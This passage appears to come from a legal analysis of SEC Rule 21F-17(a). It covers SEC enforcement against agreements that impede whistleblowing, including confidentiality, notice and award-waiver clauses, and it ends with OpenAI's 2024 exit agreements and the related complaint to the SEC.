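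A common objection is that an employee who states that she has made no report is describing the past. Mondaq's *Has The SEC Put The Proverbial Horse Before The Cart?* questions how an employer can impede a report by asking whether the employee has already made it. If she has not, her statement is true and she can still make one later.

If a severance agreement requires an employee to state that she has not filed a complaint with the SEC, someone who has filed one must lie in a signed contract, decline to sign and lose the money, or explain why she can't sign and thereby identify herself. Her original tip still stands, but the requirement could discourage her from helping the SEC further. It could also affect people who have not yet reported. An employee who knows that her severance will depend on the statement has a reason to delay reporting until she has left and been paid, and by then the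 fraud may have continued for months.

### A confidentiality duty with no usable exception

From at least 2011 to 2019, D. E. Shaw, another New York investment firm, had new employees promise not to disclose confidential information to anyone outside the firm unless the firm authorised it or a law or court order required it. An employee therefore needed permission to send such information to the SEC. A witness at KBR also needed permission, but D. E. Shaw's restriction covered far more than one interview. The SEC (2023) found that the agreements violated the rule because they had no exception for reports to the SEC.

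The exception for disclosures required by law would not cover most whistleblower tips, because no law requires an ordinary employee to send one. The firm also defined confidential information to include anything learned at work that could reasonably be expected to damage the firm if disclosed, which would almost always include evidence of fraud.

D. E. Shaw also required about 400 departing employees to state that they had filed no complaints with any government agency. In return they received deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, quotes the release, which covered "any complaints, charges, or lawsuits" made to any agency, official, regulator or court. D. E. Shaw paid $10 million.

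This case is probably the most relevant to AI companies. They have good reason to define confidential information broadly because their confidentiality agreements protect very valuable technical secrets, and their departing staff may have even more money at stake. The researcher in the skipped-test example signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined. If it has no exception for reports to the government, the SEC could treat it as a violation, even though it was designed to stop industrial espionage and nobody has threatened to use it against her.

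### Why a carve-out can fail

A company can usually avoid the problem by making an exception for reports to government agencies. D. E. Shaw, CBRE and Activision all had some language of this kind, but it failed in a different way at each company, and the SEC still found violations.

In March 2017, after the SEC had brought several cases against other firms, D. E. Shaw emailed its current employees that they could communicate with regulators without notifying the firm, whatever their contracts stated. It also changed its code of ethics and employee handbook. But it did not add similar language to its employment agreements until April 2019 or to its separation agreements until June 2023, according to Goodwin (2023). Employees who left before then therefore had to sign a contract that conflicted with an email they might have forgotten or, if they had joined after March 2017, never received.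 Someone who could lose a large payment is more likely to follow the contract than the email.

CBRE's carve-out, added in 2015, protected only the employee's right to file a charge or take part in an investigation in the future. As Davis Polk explains, the SEC decided that this did not cure the employee's statement that she had not already filed a complaint. She could not truthfully make that statement if she had already gone to the SEC, even if she was free to go back.

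Activision's agreement allowed truthful statements to agencies but undercut that permission by requiring prompt notice to the company. Peirce thought the agreement's broader sentence about communicating with the SEC resolved any doubt, and a lawyer might well read the contract that way. A former employee without a lawyer could reasonably conclude that she was free to speak but had to tell the company when she did.

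A carve-out may also allow an employee to answer the government's questions but not to contact it first. In 2017, Collector's Coffee, a collectibles company, made some investors promise not to initiate communications with the SEC or any other agency, although they could respond to a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence). Such an exception is of little use to a whistleblower, because the SEC rarely sends subpoenas about a fraud that nobody has reported to it.

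KBR's replacement wording avoids most of these problems. It states that nothing in the form prohibits the employee from reporting possible violations of federal law to any government agency, and names the Justice Department, the SEC, Congress and agency inspectors general. It adds that the employee does "not need the prior authorization of the Law Department" and is "not required to notify the company". The SEC's order quotes this language as a remedial step.

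The SEC obtained a fuller version in a 2022 settlement with The Brink's Company, an armoured transport firm. Peirce (2022), in *A Caution on the Limits of Authority*, reproduces it under the heading "Protected Rights". It covers federal, state and local agencies, and lets employees give them documents "without notice to or approval from the Company" and confidential information without owing the company damages. It also preserves employees' right to an award, because a contract can allow them to report but take away the payment for doing so.

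Peirce agreed that Brink's had broken the rule, but objected that the SEC had no power to require a promise about every government agency, because its authority extends only to communications with the SEC. She warned other companies not to assume they must copy the wording. If she is right, a company can satisfy Rule 21F-17(a) with a carve-out that mentions only the SEC. An AI researcher with such a contract would know she could report investor fraud to the SEC, but she might not know whether she could report a skipped safety test to a state agency.

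### Penalties without proof that anyone stayed silent

In the KBR order, the SEC acknowledged that it knew of no employee whom the form had prevented from contacting the agency, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce the form. It made similar acknowledgements in its cases against Activision, CBRE and Monolith Resources, a private energy company. Littler reports, however, that the SEC found D. E. Shaw's agreements had discouraged at least one former employee from communicating with SEC staff.

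Companies can reasonably object to being penalized when nobody has shown any harm. CBRE paid a penalty even though it stopped using the statement, contacted more than 800 people who had signed it and, according to Davis Polk, told over 100,000 employees worldwide about their right to file complaints. The SEC did take its cooperation into account.

Peirce objected to how the SEC interpreted the rule. In the Activision order, the SEC found that the notice clause "undermines the purpose" of the whistleblower programme, a phrase it had also used about KBR. She replied that the rule prohibits impeding communication, which is narrower than prohibiting anything that might make people less likely to report.

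Requiring proof of harm would make the most effective clauses the hardest to challenge, because a person silenced by a clause never contacts the SEC, which then has no easy way to learn that she exists. The rule's wording also gives the SEC some support, because it lists "threatening to enforce" an agreement as a violation, and a company can make a threat even if the threat fails. KBR's form is naturally read as a threat, since it warned witnesses of dismissal in the same paragraph as the restriction. Activision's notice clause is a harder case, at least in the part that Peirce quotes, which attached no penalty to silence or to speech.

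D. E. Shaw's $10 million penalty was more than twenty times the previous highest under this rule, according to *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC's Enforcement* by Calitri, whose law firm represents whistleblowers. D. E. Shaw had known about the problem since at least 2017, and large sums depended on its releases. This may explain why its penalty was so much larger than CBRE's $375,000, but the SEC does not publish a formula. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan's brokerage business paid even more, $18 million, over agreements with its clients.

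Even a $10 million fine is small for a company that pays its staff in equity worth billions. The public order, the cost of rewriting thousands of contracts and the letters to former employees probably deter it more than the fine does.

### Hansen and the limits of "impede"

One of the SEC's most contested applications of the rule did not involve a contract. An employee of NS8, a Las Vegas start-up that sold fraud-prevention software, believed the company was overstating its number of paying customers, including to investors, and sent the SEC a tip. He then raised the concern with David Hansen, a co-founder and the chief information officer, and said he would tell customers, investors and others unless NS8 corrected the figures.

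Hansen suggested that the employee talk to his supervisor or the chief executive. According to Peirce's (2022) *Statement in the Matter of David Hansen*, which draws these facts from the order, the chief executive then reduced the employee's access to one computer system and told Hansen that he had made the change look "like an error". Hansen used an administrator's account to get into the employee's work computer and left the computer and its password in the chief executive's office. The chief executive fired the employee later that week.

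The SEC fined Hansen about $100,000. It alleged that he broke the rule by restricting the employee's access to company systems and monitoring the employee's use of them, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Commissioner's Dissent Highlights Challenges In Responding To Whistleblowers* (2022).

Peirce dissented, arguing that nothing Hansen did stopped the employee from speaking to the SEC, which he had already done. Losing access to data might reduce what he could tell the agency, but he could still report to it. She also noted that the SEC had not found that Hansen knew about the tip. If limiting access to data can violate the rule, she warned, a company that learns an employee is threatening to publish confidential information may be afraid to protect it.

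The SEC's side of the argument is that staff often follow up on a tip, and the whistleblower may need documents to answer their questions. A company that cuts off his access to those documents can therefore hinder his communication with the SEC without forbidding it. This is plausible in general, but Peirce's dissent seems stronger on the facts she gives, because the SEC did not find that Hansen knew the whistleblower was communicating with it, and the chief executive, not Hansen, cut off the access.

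The disagreement matters to AI companies because they restrict access to model weights and unreleased test results for sound security reasons. Suppose the researcher complains about the skipped test and loses access to the testing records the next day. The words "any action to impede" could refer to the company's purpose or to the effect of what it did. If purpose counts, the company would be liable for cutting off access to keep evidence from the SEC, but not for doing so to prevent a leak. If effect is enough, it might be liable in either case. The Hansen settlement did not resolve which reading is correct.

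### Whether Congress authorised the rule

Section 21F, which Dodd-Frank added to the Securities Exchange Act, does not contain the rule's central prohibition. An article in The National Law Review on whether the SEC exceeded its authority points out that the section forbids an "employer" to retaliate, whereas the rule applies to any "person", and that the statute never uses the word "impede". On this view, the SEC turned a limited ban on retaliation into a general ban on obstruction.

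The SEC relies on a different part of the section, which lets it make rules "necessary or appropriate" to carry it out. When the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, it reasoned that Congress wanted people to report to it and that letting others obstruct them would defeat that purpose. The word "employer" also comes from the part of the section about retaliation. Awards are open to individuals generally, including suppliers and customers, so it would be odd if only employers were forbidden to obstruct them. Peirce herself accepts that the SEC can act to ensure "the free flow of information to the Commission".

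A federal court in New York considered the question in *SEC v. Collector's Coffee*. The SEC sued the company and its head, Mykalai Kontilai, for fraud in 2019, and later added a claim under Rule 21F-17 based on two agreements with investors. In 2015, investors who bought shares promised not to contact government agencies to prompt an investigation. In 2017, two investors promised, in settling a dispute, not to initiate contact with the SEC. When an investor spoke to the SEC anyway, the company sued him for breach and told other investors about the lawsuit.

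The defendants argued that the SEC had no authority to make the rule, that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that it could not apply to investors who had never been employees. In July 2021 the court rejected the last argument because the statute defines a whistleblower as "any individual", and it rejected the other two as well. That November Judge Marrero (2021), in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc*, ruled for the SEC on this claim without a trial. He found that the facts were not in dispute and that suing an investor for talking to the SEC was "undoubtedly" an action to impede such communication.

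The ruling is the best answer to the claim that the rule is invalid, but it comes from one trial court and does not bind other judges. The facts were also unusually bad for the defendants, who had written an express ban on contacting the SEC, gone to court to enforce it and publicised the case. Marrero did not have to decide whether an unenforced clause or a duty to notify the company impedes anyone.

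Another court could also reconsider the question. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges must now decide for themselves what section 21F allows. The change may not hurt the SEC much, because the Court also recognised that Congress can give agencies discretion, and cited the word "appropriate" as an example of language that does so.

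### What a settlement establishes

KBR, Activision, CBRE, Two Sigma and D. E. Shaw all settled. A company that settles usually neither admits nor denies the SEC's findings, and no judge decides whether the SEC has read the rule correctly. A footnote in the SEC's order against KBR states that the findings are "not binding on any other person or entity".

Companies have little reason to contest these cases. KBR's $130,000 penalty may well have been less than the cost of litigation, and rewriting a form is cheap. As a result, many orders show what the SEC considers a violation, but there are almost no court decisions on whether that view is correct. Companies and their lawyers still follow the orders closely because the SEC could bring the next case against them. But a later group of commissioners who agreed with Peirce could stop bringing cases over notice clauses without changing the rule.

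A settlement with another company is therefore not a ruling on an employee's own contract. If her employer sued her for going to the SEC, she could rely on the text of the rule and on *Collector's Coffee*, and argue that enforcing the clause would violate public policy. She would have a strong case if the contract required prior approval, as KBR's form did, but if it required only notice, she would be relying mostly on the SEC's interpretation.

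### Trade secrets

Rule 21F-17(a) restricts what a company may do to stop a report, but if an employee sends technical documents to the SEC, the company might still accuse her of misappropriating trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives her immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

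She may also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, which keeps it from the public. If she sues her employer for retaliating over the report, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

The immunity is broader than Rule 21F-17(a) in one way, because it covers reports of any suspected violation of law to officials at every level of government. A researcher could use it to send a California agency evidence that her company had broken the state's AI safety law, a report that the SEC rule does not protect.

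Congress also required employers to mention the immunity, or refer to a policy that does, in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs confidential information. An employer can still sue a worker who never received this notice, but it can't recover its legal fees from her or the extra damages that the Act allows for wilful misappropriation.

The immunity has several gaps. It covers liability under trade-secret law but does not mention breach of contract, so an employer might still sue for violating the confidentiality agreement. It does not excuse unlawful access, such as breaking into a system to get the documents. It also may not end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case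 because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether he qualified.

For AI employees, the most important limit on the immunity is who can receive the information. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics or nonprofit evaluators such as METR, even if they understand the danger much better than any government official would. Suppose the researcher wants an expert opinion on whether skipping the cyberattack test was reckless. She can show the technical records to her lawyer, or to the SEC if she suspects fraud. But the immunity does not cover her if she shows them to an outside safety researcher she trusts, even if they both keep the information secret.

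## Contract clauses that waive the right to a whistleblower award

Some contracts let employees contact the SEC but make them give up any payment for doing so. The shoe retailer Foot Locker put such an award waiver in its separation agreements. The clause, quoted in the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), confirmed that departing employees could file a charge with the SEC or take part in its investigations, but had them waive "the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits" that resulted. The SEC treats this as a violation of Rule 21F-17(a), even though the rule is about communication and does not mention money.

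### How a person earns an award

Section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act (15 U.S.C. § 78u-6) requires the SEC to pay a whistleblower who voluntarily gives it original information that leads to a successful SEC case with sanctions of more than $1 million.

Information is *original* if it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it from someone else. She can't just repeat a newspaper article or an allegation from a court hearing, unless she was the source of it.

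A report is *voluntary* if the employee makes it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the subject, so an employee who waits for an investigator to contact her usually loses her eligibility for an award. She can still report to her company first. Under the SEC's rules, if she then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported on the date of her internal report.

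To qualify for an award, an employee must also send the information to the SEC herself, in the form it requires. If she tells only a journalist, she gets no award, even if the SEC reads the article and brings a case.

The rules generally deny awards to people whose main job is compliance or internal audit, with exceptions such as for those who report internally and then wait 120 days. This exclusion probably doesn't cover a researcher who designs safety tests. It might cover someone whose job is to check that the company follows its safety policy, and she should ask a lawyer before assuming she qualifies.

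### What an award comes to

An award requires sanctions of more than $1 million to be ordered, even if less is eventually collected. All the whistleblowers in a case share a total of 10 to 30 percent of the money collected.

Suppose the SEC orders an AI company to pay $20 million for lying to investors about its safety tests, and collects all of it. A single whistleblower would receive between $2 million (10 percent) and $6 million (30 percent).

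The eCFR's *Criteria for determining amount of award* lists the factors the SEC uses to set the award percentage. A whistleblower can receive more if her information was important, if she helped the investigators or if she first used the company's internal reporting system. She can receive less if she took part in the fraud, delayed unreasonably or obstructed that system. The SEC may also consider the danger the violation posed to "investors or others". So although a danger to the public can't make a report eligible for an award, it can increase the award for reporting a fraud that concealed the danger.

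For smaller awards, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should receive the full 30 percent. This applies if 30 percent of the money collected is $5 million or less and no factors that reduce an award are present. The SEC can still refuse the maximum if the whistleblower gave only limited help or if paying it would be against the public interest. According to SEC staff guidance, about three-quarters of the awards made by the time it was issued were in this smaller group.

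The presumption stops applying when the SEC collects more than about $16.7 million, because 30 percent of that is $5 million. A whistleblower can therefore receive less in a larger case than in a smaller one. She would presumptively receive $4.8 million if the SEC collected $16 million, but could receive as little as $2 million if it collected $20 million. The rules forbid the SEC to reduce an award because of its size, which makes this outcome less likely but does not rule it out.

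| Sanctions ordered | Money collected | Possible award | Presumption of 30 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $20 million | $2 million to $6 million | No |
| $20 million | $5 million | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Yes, unless the SEC expects to collect much more |
| $20 million | Nothing | Nothing, unless money comes in later | Nothing to apply it to |
| $148,000 | $148,000 | Nothing | No |

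The last row shows Foot Locker's $148,000 penalty. Thirty percent of that would be $44,400, but the SEC pays no award because the sanctions are below $1 million. Its rules let it combine proceedings that arise from the same facts, so a small penalty could count toward the $1 million if it accompanied a larger fraud case. Most penalties for award waivers have been below $1 million, so a person who reports only an unlawful waiver will usually earn no award.

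Whistleblowers also risk receiving nothing if the company cannot pay. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to investigators, identified witnesses and saved them considerable time. The SEC decided that this person deserved an award but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money. The same could happen to someone who reports an AI start-up that has already spent its investors' money on computing.

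### Award totals in 2025 and 2026

The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, which ended that September, and denied awards to 275. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people in fiscal 2026. Both totals were below the $255 million awarded in 2024 and far below the 2023 figure, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

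A few very large awards account for much of this variation. One award in April 2026 exceeded $50 million, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026). That is almost a third of the year's total. The average award was about $1.25 million in fiscal 2025 and $2.4 million in fiscal 2026, but most recipients probably got less.

These sums are small compared with the equity that some AI employees hold. An employee with $40 million in shares is unlikely to risk them for a chance at $2 million, so an award waiver may have little effect on whether she reports. A waiver could matter much more to a recent hire, a contractor or someone who has already lost her unvested shares. Awards also help whistleblowers get lawyers, many of whom work for a share of the award. Anyone claiming an award anonymously must have a lawyer, and a waiver gives lawyers less reason to take the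 case.

### The SEC's argument

The SEC's case against award waivers has four steps:

1. Congress chose payment as one way to get people to report securities violations.
2. An award waiver takes the payment away from the person who signs it.
3. Some people who would report if they could be paid will not report otherwise.
4. Taking away the payment therefore impedes communication with the SEC, even if the contract leaves the employee free to speak.

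Section 21F is headed "Securities whistleblower incentives and protection", and it requires the SEC to pay whistleblowers who qualify.

A waiver might not prevent the SEC from paying an award. Under the statute, the SEC "shall pay" awards except to certain listed people, such as those convicted of a related crime, and people who signed a waiver are not on the list. The SEC would probably pay such a person, and her former employer would have to decide whether to sue her for breaking the agreement. But the clause can still discourage an employee from reporting, because if she reads that she is "waiving the right" to an award, she will probably believe it.

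The third step is plausible, since reporting can end a career and people weigh that risk against what they may gain. The SEC has not shown that this happened at Foot Locker, where it knew of nobody who had declined to report. Some people would report out of conscience without payment, but the SEC needs only to claim that others would not.

### Whether removing a reward impedes anyone

The fourth step is the most disputed. An employee with no chance of an award can still send the same email to the same official as an employee who expects $6 million. Similarly, a city that withdraws a reward for information about a burglary may receive fewer tips, but few people would say it was impeding witnesses.

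The SEC could reply that the company, unlike the city, may be the one under investigation. A closer comparison would be a burglary suspect who pays a witness to turn down the reward. The witness is still free to talk, but the deal's main use to the suspect is to make talking less attractive.

That reply helps explain why award waivers are objectionable, but it doesn't fully answer the textual objection. In the Foot Locker order, the SEC found that the clause "raised impediments to participation in the Commission's whistleblower program". Participating in the programme includes applying for an award, but the rule mentions only communication. Commissioner Peirce objected to a similar shift in wording when the SEC penalised Activision for its notice clause. Her objection seems stronger for award waivers because, unlike a notice clause, they put no condition on speaking with the SEC.

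Companies can also point to what Congress wrote elsewhere in Dodd-Frank. The Act created a parallel award programme at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and similar contracts, and provided that no agreement could waive the "rights and remedies" in that programme's section. It added a similar sentence to section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley. Section 21F contains no such sentence. A judge could infer that Congress knew how to forbid award waivers and chose not to for the SEC's programme.

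### The Exchange Act's ban on waiving compliance

The SEC can counter that inference by pointing to the general ban on waivers already in the Securities Exchange Act. Section 29(a), part of the original 1934 law, voids any contract term that binds a person "to waive compliance" with the Act or rules made under it. Section 21F is part of the Act, so Congress may have seen no need to repeat the ban there.

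It is uncertain whether section 29(a) applies to award waivers. In *Shearson/American Express v. McMahon* (1987), the Supreme Court held that it forbids waiving only the substantive obligations that the Act imposes. The Court therefore allowed investors to agree in advance to arbitrate their disputes. The duty to pay an award looks like a substantive obligation, which favours the SEC. But the SEC owes that duty, not the employer, so a company can argue that an employee who waives an award has not excused the company from any obligation under the Act.

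Courts have also allowed people to settle securities claims that had already arisen, and a company could argue that an award waiver is similar. The comparison is weak for most departing employees, who would be giving up a right they don't yet have and can't value. That right exists only after the SEC has brought a successful case, which may be years after they leave.

If section 29(a) makes the waiver void, a court would not enforce it, but the SEC would still need Rule 21F-17(a) to penalize the company for writing it. The company can argue that a void clause impedes nobody. The SEC can answer, as LawAI does about other restrictive agreements, that a clause can deter people even if no court would enforce it.

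### Why ordinary severance agreements contain similar waivers

A company may have an innocent reason for using an award waiver. Departing employees routinely give up money claims against their employer in return for severance, and discrimination law allows a waiver that looks very similar. In *EEOC v. Cosmair* (1987), a federal appeals court held that an employee could sign away her right to recover money from a charge, but not her right to file one with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination.

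Foot Locker's clause likewise let employees file charges with several agencies, including the EEOC, but had them waive any personal relief, even relief that an agency sought on their behalf. A lawyer may have taken language written for discrimination claims and added the SEC to the list of agencies. That would explain how a company could adopt the clause without intending to hide fraud.

In a discrimination case, the employer pays the employee to compensate her for the harm it caused. If she has already accepted severance to settle that claim, the waiver stops her from collecting twice for the same injury. The SEC, by contrast, pays whistleblower awards from a fund of sanctions it has collected from people who broke securities law, and these awards don't compensate anyone for an injury. The company owes the same penalty whether or not a whistleblower receives an award. An award waiver therefore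 saves the company money only if it makes an investigation less likely or less successful.

This is a good reason to reject the comparison with ordinary releases. It shows that award waivers serve no legitimate financial purpose. However, a judge could agree and still hold that the rule does not prohibit the waivers.

### Court rulings under the False Claims Act

Courts have faced a similar problem under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The person who sues usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Companies have tried to block these suits by citing a release the person signed earlier.

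In *United States ex rel. Green v. Northrop* (1995), a former Northrop employee had settled an employment dispute and released his claims against the aerospace company. He then brought a False Claims Act suit alleging that Northrop had defrauded the government, which had not known of his allegations until he sued. The federal appeals court that covers California refused to enforce the release. It reasoned that Congress had offered insiders a share of the recovery to encourage them to provide information, and that enforcing such releases would destroy that incentive. This reasoning is close to the first three steps of the SEC's argument.

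Two years later, in *United States ex rel. Hall v. Teledyne Wah Chang Albany*, the same court enforced a release. The government had learned of the allegations and investigated them before the employee signed, so the release did not deprive it of information. Two other federal appeals courts later enforced releases for similar reasons in *Ritchie* (2009) and *Radcliffe* (2010).

Suppose the researcher in the skipped-test example leaves her company, signs an award waiver, and later tells the SEC that the company lied to investors about the test. If the SEC did not know about the lie before she came forward, *Green* supports her. If the SEC had finished investigating the lie before she signed, the company could rely on *Hall*.

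Under the reasoning in *Hall*, a court might enforce a waiver of an SEC award against the researcher if she reported to the SEC while still employed and signed the waiver a month later, because the SEC would already have her information. That would be an odd result, since she would have come forward sooner and taken a greater risk. The SEC may also still need her to explain documents and identify witnesses, and the waiver would give her less reason to do so. The rule against impeding communication protects those later conversations as well as the first tip.

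The False Claims Act rulings also help the SEC because a general release more naturally covers a suit under that Act, which is a claim against the company, than an SEC award, which is not. But these courts decided only whether a company could use a release to defeat a lawsuit, not whether it broke the law by writing one.

### From BlueLinx to the 2024 group of seven

The SEC began to penalise award waivers in August 2016. BlueLinx, a building-products distributor in Atlanta, told departing employees that they could file complaints with the SEC and other agencies but were "waiving the right to any monetary recovery". The company had added the clause in 2013, almost two years after Rule 21F-17 took effect, and about 160 employees had signed its severance agreements. BlueLinx paid a $265,000 penalty, which covered both the waiver and restrictions on disclosing confidential information.

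A week later the health insurer Health Net paid $340,000. Its severance agreements had at first mentioned section 21F and made employees give up the right to apply for an award under it. That wording is unlikely to have been borrowed from a discrimination release. In 2013 Health Net removed the reference to the section but kept a general waiver of money from government proceedings, which it used until October 2015. The SEC objected to both versions, so under the SEC's reading, a company can violate the rule without mentioning whistleblower awards.

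In September 2023 the SEC applied the same reading to Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, which paid $225,000. Its separation agreements also let employees file complaints with government agencies but made them waive any award.

A year later, in September 2024, the SEC settled with seven public companies that had put award waivers in employment, separation and other agreements, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*. They included the credit bureaus Equifax and TransUnion and the software company AppFolio. The seven companies paid more than $3 million in total, with penalties ranging from $19,500 for Smart for Life, a small food company, to almost $1.4 million for the hospital operator Acadia Healthcare. Only Acadia's penalty was above the $1 million needed for a whistleblower award.

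### Foot Locker and the Atkins commission

The SEC announced its settlement with Foot Locker on 22 May 2026. About 148 departing employees had signed the waiver between July 2020 and June 2024. They included senior executives and staff in finance and legal roles, who are among the people most likely to learn of a fraud on investors. Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000.

The Foot Locker settlement was the SEC's first of this kind since January 2025 and the first under Paul Atkins, who became chair that April, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury found it notable that the SEC acted even though there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors. Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) treats the settlement as a sign of continuity with the previous chair, Gary Gensler. It shows that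 the SEC still objected to award waivers after its leadership changed, but one modest case can't support a strong prediction about future enforcement, especially as Debevoise expects the current SEC to bring fewer such cases.

Foot Locker started to remove the waiver in March 2024, before SEC staff contacted it, but it missed some templates, and some agreements contained the clause until June. The law firms differ on when the removal was finished. Troutman describes it as complete before the SEC made contact, while Debevoise links the last corrections to a call from SEC staff in June. The order does not give the date of the contact. In it, the SEC credits Foot Locker both for starting early and for acting promptly after staff contacted it, which suggests that some work remained at that point.

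Foot Locker settled "without admitting" the findings. SEC settlements had traditionally said "without admitting or denying", but the agency had dropped its ban on public denials four days earlier, so the company could dispute the findings in public. No court has ruled on whether an award waiver violates Rule 21F-17(a). *Collector's Coffee* concerned express bans on contacting the SEC.

Debevoise notes that Foot Locker's penalty comes to $1,000 per agreement and suggests that the SEC may use this as a benchmark. Ten years earlier, BlueLinx paid about $1,650 per signer, though for more than one kind of clause. At Foot Locker's rate, an AI company that had collected waivers from 5,000 employees would pay $5 million, less than the $6 million that one of those employees could earn by reporting a $20 million fraud.

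## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, lawyers for one or more current or former OpenAI employees accused the company of using consent clauses and award waivers, which the SEC had already penalised at companies such as KBR, BlueLinx and D. E. Shaw. The accusation followed a controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements that did not at first involve the SEC.

### The exit papers

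On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, according to a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. People who declined to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

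In a letter to an employee who had resigned, OpenAI (2024) wrote that anyone with vested units, its form of equity, had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". In return, the release offered only equity that the employee had already earned, and no severance.

On 22 May Vox published more documents. In two cases OpenAI had given departing employees seven days to sign long and complicated papers. When one asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its approach and told him that people who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers, which a private company organises so that its shareholders can sell their shares for cash.

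The documents setting up the company that held the equity also allowed that company to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and to choose who could sell in a tender offer. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### OpenAI's reversal

OpenAI first gave an assurance about people who did not sign. When Vox (2024) asked whether this changed its policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it, that he had not known about it and that he was embarrassed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month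 earlier.

Altman signed the 2023 documents that gave the company power over vested equity, and Kwon signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. Their signatures make it harder to treat the provision as a mistake by junior staff, though they do not prove that either man knew about it, because executives sign many papers they have not read closely. Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

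OpenAI then promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. In a statement to CNBC, which Quartz reproduces, it also said it would release former employees from their existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. In a memo to former staff, the company confirmed that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed.

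This was a substantial concession, but it dealt only with criticism and the cancellation of equity. The statement did not mention confidentiality duties or award waivers, which became central to the SEC complaint. It also did not guarantee everyone access to tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", not that they could sell regardless of what they had signed or said.

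### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns, designed so that employees can verify the anonymity
- freedom for current and former employees to raise concerns with the public
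- no retaliation against those who do

These requests go well beyond Rule 21F-17(a). The signatories asked companies to give up a power that the law mostly lets them keep. The complaint to the SEC was narrower, but it relied on a rule that already bound OpenAI.

### The letter of 1 July 2024

The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto had filed a formal complaint with the SEC by the end of June. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) described the complaint as a request to investigate both the agreements and any misconduct they might have deterred employees from disclosing. On 1 July the firm sent a follow-up letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, urging an immediate investigation.

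The Washington Post obtained the letter and reported on it on 13 July. Senator Grassley's office later gave a copy to the Associated Press and said that legally protected whistleblowers had provided it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The formal complaint and the names of the people who made it are still confidential.

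In a press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the firm listed four alleged violations:

1. Non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
2. Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves contained securities violations.
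4. Employees had to waive the payments that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* quotes one of the whistleblowers, who told the Post that the contracts sent the message "we don't want … employees talking to federal regulators".

Kohn also suggested that the agreements might violate federal obstruction laws. The letter cites a criminal statute against harming someone in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. A restrictive contract alone would probably not violate that statute, because the statute covers retaliation for information already given, and most people have given none when they sign a contract.

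### How closely the allegations match earlier SEC orders

The lawyers told the SEC that they had attached the agreements as exhibits, but the exhibits are not public. The best available evidence of OpenAI's wording is a redacted 2024 release that accompanied the 60-day letter. It appears to be one of three versions that Vox published, and nobody has said publicly whether the SEC received it. Other employees may have signed harsher or milder terms.

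The release contains a carve-out that the four allegations do not mention. Under paragraph 5, nothing in the agreement prevents the employee from "giving information to" any state or federal agency. The paragraph does not name the SEC, though it does name the EEOC and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law. A lawyer would conclude that "any" agency includes the SEC, but an employee without a lawyer might not, especially after reading the stricter paragraphs that follow.

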